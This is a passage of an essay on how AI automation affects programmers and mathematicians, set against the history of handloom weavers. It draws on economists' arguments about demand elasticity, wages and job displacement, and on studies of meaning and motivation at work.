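Noah Smith's *The end of the age of heroes* describes progress with a similar comparison. Smith recalls a great-uncle who could usually multiply large numbers in his head faster than Smith could with a pocket calculator. Employers once valued that ability, but it is now a curiosity. As with the human computers, this loss is easy to accept because few people wanted to keep the work.

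In *Why craft-lovers are losing their craft*, the programmer Hong Minhee (2026) uses the Luddites to argue that programmers should blame how employers use AI rather than AI itself. He quotes Marx's remark that workers needed time "to distinguish between machinery and its employment by capital". On this view, the mill owner alienated the weaver, and the loom was only his instrument. Lawson can still write code by hand, but an employer who compares his output with that of colleagues using AI will penalise him for it. As evidence, Hong cites his own job, which is funded by grants and foundations, so no manager measures his output. He writes by hand the code that interests him and gives repetitive tests to a model.

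Hong concedes that even without capitalism the machine would be faster than people, and that any society would have to decide what to do about the difference. This matters more for mathematicians than for programmers. Managers set the output goals for Amazon's programmers, and a different owner could have dropped them. But no manager pressed Duminil-Copin to use AI, and he would also have lost his open problems if a public laboratory had solved them.

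*The loom-maker's luddism* compares programmers to the people who built the looms rather than to the weavers. It argues that programmers wrote software that did the work of filing clerks, and objected to automation on moral grounds only when it reached their own work. The writer trained as a programmer, could not find a job as one and packs meat in a grocery store, so has no comfortable position to defend. The writer would rather see workers own the new machines through cooperatives than try to stop them.

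The essay also estimates the hand labour in a medieval shirt at 500 hours of spinning, 72 of weaving and 7 of sewing. At the American minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, the shirt would cost about $4,200. The spinning figure is little more than a guess, but even with a tenth as much spinning, the shirt would cost over $900. However, this compares the Middle Ages with the present, and families in the weavers' own lifetimes gained much less from cheaper cloth.

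Programmers who claim to be defending everybody can fairly be accused of hypocrisy, but their loss is no less real. The handloom weavers had also prospered from machines that ruined the hand spinners.

### Output per worker and the value of one more worker

Acemoglu and Johnson use the weavers to warn other economists against the "productivity bandwagon", the belief that rising output per worker always raises wages. Employers hire based on how much one more worker would add, and a machine can reduce that amount even while it raises average output. Suppose ten clerks answer 100 letters a day, and new software lets two clerks answer them all. Output per clerk rises from 10 letters a day to 50, but a third clerk would add nothing, because no letters would be left to answer.

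The other eight clerks need new jobs. Cheaper output may increase sales so much that the same industry hires them back, or it may create jobs in a related industry, as cheap yarn did for weavers. Acemoglu and Johnson consider entirely new tasks more important. Railways and heavy industry created many such tasks in the second half of the nineteenth century, including design, repair and office work.

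Workers also need enough power to claim a share of the gains. Before 1832 fewer than a tenth of British men could vote, and workers had no legal right to bargain as a group. Mill owners reportedly agreed not to hire anyone who had left another local mill.

Acemoglu and Johnson conclude that people choose what machines are for. They want AI to give workers better information and new tasks, and they fear that employers will use it to replace people or watch them more closely. They wrote in April 2024, before coding agents could finish long projects, and the two uses now look harder to separate. When Sumner ported Bun, AI let him do a job he could not have done alone in that time, but it also eliminated a year of work for three engineers.

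### When cheaper output creates jobs

Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, works out when an industry will hire more people as its machines improve. If each worker produces *A* and there are *L* workers, total output is *A* × *L*. If firms compete, they pass their savings on to customers, so the price is inversely proportional to *A*. When output per worker rises tenfold, the price falls to a tenth.

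The elasticity of demand, *e*, is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 per cent. When output per worker rises by a factor of *A* and the price falls by the same factor, sales grow by a factor of *A* to the power *e*, if *e* stays constant. The number of workers therefore changes by a factor of *A* to the power (*e* − 1).

With *A* = 10 and *e* = 1.5, customers buy about 32 times as much, and the industry needs about 3.2 times as many workers. With *e* = 0.5, they buy only about 3.2 times as much, and the industry needs about a third of its old workforce. If *e* is exactly 1, employment does not change.

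American cotton mills went through both stages. During the nineteenth century output per worker rose nearly thirtyfold, but people bought a hundred times as much cloth, so the industry needed more than three times as many workers. Population growth and higher incomes account for some of the increase in sales. In 1958 makers of woven cloth still employed more than 300,000 production workers in the United States, but by 2011 they employed 16,000. Some of the decline was due to imports, particularly after the mid-1990s, but Bessen attributes most of it to technology and changing demand.

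Bessen's explanation is that people value some uses of cloth far more than others. They will pay a great deal for their first set of clothes but will buy curtains only if cloth is cheap. While cloth is expensive, most people can't afford most of its uses, and each price cut makes many more of them affordable. Once people have all the clothes and curtains they want, further price cuts increase sales very little. Bessen's estimates, which he describes as very rough, show the same change in other industries.

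| Product | Early elasticity | Later elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 in 1810 | 0.02 in 1995 |
| Steel | 3.49 in 1860 | 0.16 in 1982 |
| Cars | 6.77 in 1910 | 0.15 in 2007 |

The formula counts only the total number of workers, but an industry can add workers while a craft within it disappears. In the figures that Acemoglu and Johnson reproduce, the British cotton industry employed 366,000 people in 1820 and 455,000 in 1862. Over the same period, handloom weaving almost died out.

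### How much software and how many proofs people want

Software has behaved like cloth in the early stage of mechanization. Programmers' tools improved enormously after the 1960s and employers hired more programmers, although this may be partly because computers also became cheaper and far more common. Many people, such as shop owners who need to track their stock, still want programs they cannot afford, so demand may remain elastic for some time.

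Even so, the work could change completely. Suppose a program takes ten hours, with eight spent writing the code and two spent deciding what it should do and checking that it does it. If an agent takes over all the writing and costs very little, each programmer can produce five times as many programs. With an elasticity of 1.5, employment more than doubles, but programmers spend every hour deciding and checking. Lawson would still have a job, possibly a well-paid one, but without the part he liked.

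The need to check software may already be limiting how much of it people can use. Ammann (2026), in a research plan for the British funding agency ARIA, writes that agents produce more software in an hour than human teams used to produce in months, while the ability to verify it has not kept up. This benefits people who check code until machines can do most of the checking. Bessen points out that if a machine can do all of the work, demand no longer affects employment, so his formula applies only while the work still needs people.

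The demand for proofs is harder to describe because hardly anyone buys them one at a time. In *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress* (2026), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts two views of how mathematics advances. On the checklist view, mathematicians make progress by proving the major conjectures on a list. On the open-ended view, people keep reconsidering what they want from mathematics. If the checklist view is right, machines could satisfy the demand for proofs much as mills satisfied the demand for cloth. Calegari's account of number theory, in which answers lead to further questions, fits the open-ended view better.

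A question that interests mathematicians creates a job only if someone pays for the answer, and nobody can reliably predict which answers will be useful. Barak recalls on his blog, Windows on Theory, that in 1940 the mathematician G. H. Hardy thought "real mathematics" had no effect on war. Hardy's own subject, number theory, later became essential to encryption.

Ammann's programme could also vastly increase demand for proofs. It aims to make formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system does what it should, much faster and more widely available. But AI would supply nearly all of these proofs and people would mainly specify what to prove, so the extra demand would not bring back the old job of finding them.

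### Knowledge that everyone can use at once

Cloth had to be made for every family, but once a theorem has been proved, any number of people can use the proof. AI could therefore benefit users more than the power loom did. A poor family in 1820 had to save for a shirt, while a poor student can read a published proof as easily as a rich student can.

Automation is worse for producers of mental work than it was for handloom weavers. In 1820 the mills could not yet make enough cloth for everyone, so weavers could still sell theirs, though at very low prices. A mathematician who proves a theorem a week after a machine has published the same proof has almost nothing to offer. Software falls between cloth and theorems, because copying a program costs almost nothing but different customers want different programs.

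Mathematicians also take problems away from one another, and Gans notes that when the reclusive Grigori Perelman solved a Millennium problem on his own, they did not mourn but awarded him a Fields Medal. Gans also thinks people can still work on a solved problem for what they learn from it, though he admits they may lack the self-control. He is right that a human solver uses up a problem as completely as a machine does. But the scale is different, because Perelman left his colleagues plenty of other problems, whereas OpenAI released 722 papers in a day.

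Each person has to acquire her own understanding, which makes understanding more like cloth than a proof is. If one mathematician understands a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, anyone else who wants to understand it still has to learn it. This is the most hopeful part of the comparison for mathematicians who teach, and Barak expects education to remain as important as ever.

### Salaries and piece rates

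When the piece rate fell, a Bolton weaver earned less and had to weave more to make up for it. A professor's salary does not fall when a machine proves a theorem, and the university may not react for years. A professor with a permanent post is not under the same pressure to publish more.

Younger mathematicians are closer to the weavers' position. Suppose a department used to hire postdocs who had written about four papers, and AI lets every applicant write eight. The department still has one post, so a candidate now needs eight papers to have the same chance that four gave her before. According to an article in the Taipei Times (2026), the outcome depends on how quickly mathematicians agree on new standards for work done with AI, and other professions could copy those standards. Judging candidates by their explanations would at least remove the reason to produce more papers.

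A salary is secure only while there is a reason to pay it. Po-Shen Loh, who coached the American team for the International Mathematical Olympiad, said that society had paid mathematicians because only a few trained people could solve certain problems. Yicai Global's *All Sectors Must Explain Their Existence and Value to Society* (2026) reports his conclusion that mathematicians must now rethink what their research provides. Loh's explanation leaves out teaching, which pays for many university posts. Still, a salary mostly delays the loss of income and shifts much of it to people who do not yet have a post.

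### Machines that learn from the workers' output

An AI model learns from the code, pictures or proofs of the people it may replace, whereas Cartwright could build a power loom without cloth from thousands of weavers. This difference is smaller than it looks, since Taylor's managers also collected what workers knew and turned it into rules. But Taylor had to study machinists in person, one trade at a time, while a developer can train a single model on the published work of many professions without meeting any of the people who did it.

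*The loom-maker's luddism* connects this with what Marx called the "general intellect", the shared knowledge of a society, which he expected machines to embody. It follows Marx in seeing the tragedy as the owners keeping the extra wealth, and calls for open models that anyone can run. By this argument, workers have a claim to some of the income because they helped make the machine. A weaver who lost his work to a loom may have needed the money more, but he had no such claim.

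A share of an AI company's profits, paid through something like the musicians' fund, would not give mathematicians the credit they wanted or colleagues who would build on their ideas. They mostly gave their theorems away and never expected to be paid for each use.

### Months instead of decades

Manufacturers had to build and house every power loom and find somebody to mind it. This is partly why hand weaving took decades to disappear, and many weavers could keep at it for the rest of their working lives, however badly it paid. An AI company with enough computers can start thousands of copies of a model at once. In mathematics, nine months passed between the first set of First Proof questions and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, while a doctorate often takes five years. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) notes that mathematicians had decades to get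 used to machines being better at arithmetic.

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Princeton computer scientist Narayanan (2026) gives reasons to expect slower change in most jobs. He compares AI with the industrial revolution in scale, but argues that no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work, because people have to turn an invention into useful products and then reorganise their work around them. Electricity took decades to change how factories operated.

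This argument is convincing for hospitals and law firms, which have regulators, clients and old equipment to consider. Mathematicians are much less protected, because a published proof settles a conjecture without anyone having to reorganise a workplace first.

Slow change also harmed the weavers, because it gave newcomers time to join a failing trade. A student who hears about the Riemann proof this year can at least choose another subject. Sudden change most hurts people halfway through their training, who have paid for a skill but not yet earned anything from it.

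### Whether displaced people will have anywhere to go

The history of the textile industry only partly supports the usual reassurance that people displaced by machines move on to work that machines cannot do. Many of the hand spinners who moved to weaving later lost that work too. Their grandchildren fared better with work on the railways.

The blogger theahura (2026) argues in *AI is not a normal technology* that AI will not lead to new jobs for people as the railways did. If AI can do everything better than people, and employers give each job to whoever does it better, then AI will also do any new job it creates. If AI lacks a skill, a company can pay people to record themselves at work and train the next model on the recordings. Ricardo made much the same argument in an 1821 letter quoted by Acemoglu and Johnson, writing that if machinery could do all of labour's work, "there would be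 no demand for labor".

Economists usually reply that even if AI is better at everything, the number of computers is limited, so their owners will use them where they earn most and leave some work to people. This is correct, but it does not guarantee that the remaining work will pay a living wage, because, as Wiener explained, the cost of doing the work by machine still limits a person's pay.

AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* is more optimistic. It argues that workers gain most if AI is far better than people at the jobs it takes. A machine that is only slightly better than a worker replaces the worker without lowering prices much. A far better one lowers prices for everyone, and people may spend what they save on things that still need human work. A gardener could benefit from this as long as machines can't garden, but it offers less to a mathematician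 who has to become a gardener.

The economist Filipe Campante (2026), in *AI being great at math makes human mathematicians more valuable, not less*, expects experts to gain within their own fields. He bases this partly on an experiment with readers of the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. One group tried to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones, while a control group saw only real photographs, with no mention of AI. Afterwards the first group reported less trust in the news on many platforms, including the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, but visited its website more often and were more likely to keep their subscriptions. Campante reasons that when people find it harder to tell what is true, they place more value on anyone who can help, even if the helper has also become less reliable. By this reasoning, a human expert who can work out what an AI has done should become more valuable.

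The experiment is good evidence about news, but proofs differ from photographs because a reader can run Lean to certify a proof and has no program that certifies a photograph as real. OpenAI had already produced a Lean version of the Navier–Stokes proof, which is Campante's example. Experts still have to explain the proof and confirm that the formal statement means what people think it means. His argument holds for those tasks until an AI can explain its proofs to non-experts and persuade them to trust the explanation.

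Loh (2026), in *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?*, is even more hopeful, though he starts from the frightening premise that there is no example of a vastly more capable species leaving control of its future to a less capable one. He concludes that if people want humanity to flourish, they must keep control of AI by putting a human expert in charge wherever a system could do serious damage, from banking to drinking water. Loh thinks this would create far more skilled jobs than there are people to fill them. AI companies would then have to slow to the pace of the people overseeing their systems, or disasters would force them to.

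Loh's argument does not depend on people being better than AI at anything, so theahura's reasoning does not refute it. People can refuse to give a job to a machine that does it better, as chess fans do when they pay to watch human players. But Loh has shown only that these jobs are needed, not that anyone will pay for them. A water company saves money every year it leaves a post empty, until something goes wrong. The experts would also need somewhere to learn their subjects, and AI is taking over the tasks beginners used to practise on.

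Even a mathematician as well informed as Daniel Litt is uncertain about the future of his field. In August he told The Philadelphia Inquirer that there was a chance of a world in which "human expertise in mathematics is totally lost". In an essay from the same month, which Kasirzadeh quotes, he was "broadly optimistic that mathematics will survive and flourish" if mathematicians reform their institutions.

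Bessen found that only one of the 271 occupations in the 1950 American census, lift operator, had disappeared by 2010 mainly because of automation. Machines usually took over part of a job and left the rest to people. Employers following the Babbage principle also kept a few well-paid experts for the difficult steps. The results of 2026 make this record a weaker guide, because proving theorems was the difficult step. For now, experts have plenty left to do, such as directing agents and explaining proofs, but none of it looks permanently out of reach for AI.

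### Meaning and motivation across occupations

Most of this evidence is about jobs and pay. One widely quoted study of how AI affects the meaning of skilled work can't be relied on, because MIT announced in May 2025 that it had no confidence in the data or the findings. The study, by MIT doctoral student Aidan Toner-Rodgers, claimed in late 2024 that an AI tool had helped materials scientists discover more but had left most of them less satisfied.

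Research on robots is sounder. In "Robots, Meaning, and Self-Determination" (2024), Milena Nikolova, Femke Cnossen and Boris Nikolaev compared what workers in 20 European countries said about their jobs with how many robots their industries had installed. Workers in industries that added more robots found their work less meaningful and felt they had less control over it. Doubling the number of robots reduced both meaning and control by only about 1 per cent, but some industries have many times more robots than others. The loss of control was mainly among people with repetitive tasks, while working with computers seemed to help people keep some independence.

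These results apply better to factory work than to mental work such as mathematics. An industrial robot sets the pace for the people around it, much as a power loom did. A programmer can stop an AI agent whenever she likes, unless she has to keep it running to meet her manager's deadline. The surveys also reached only people who still had jobs.

Suqing Wu and four colleagues reported four experiments on generative AI, with about 3,500 people, in a 2025 paper in *Scientific Reports*. Participants did a short office task, such as drafting a social media post, with or without AI, and then did a different task without it. AI improved the first piece of work, but people who had used it did no better on the second task than those who hadn't. The AI users felt more in control once they were working without it, but their interest in the work fell by about 11 per cent and their boredom rose by about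 20 per cent.

Shen and Tamkin found that programmers enjoyed their tasks about equally with and without AI. This is compatible with Wu and colleagues' result, because they asked how people felt after the AI was gone. Perhaps work by hand seems duller to someone who has just watched a machine do something similar in seconds. If so, a mathematician who uses AI may enjoy her own calculations less afterward.

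But the participants had no particular attachment to writing social media posts, and the experimenters decided when to take the AI away. Hong also switches between working with a model and working by hand, but he does not complain of boredom. He chooses when to switch, and he writes the code he cares about himself.
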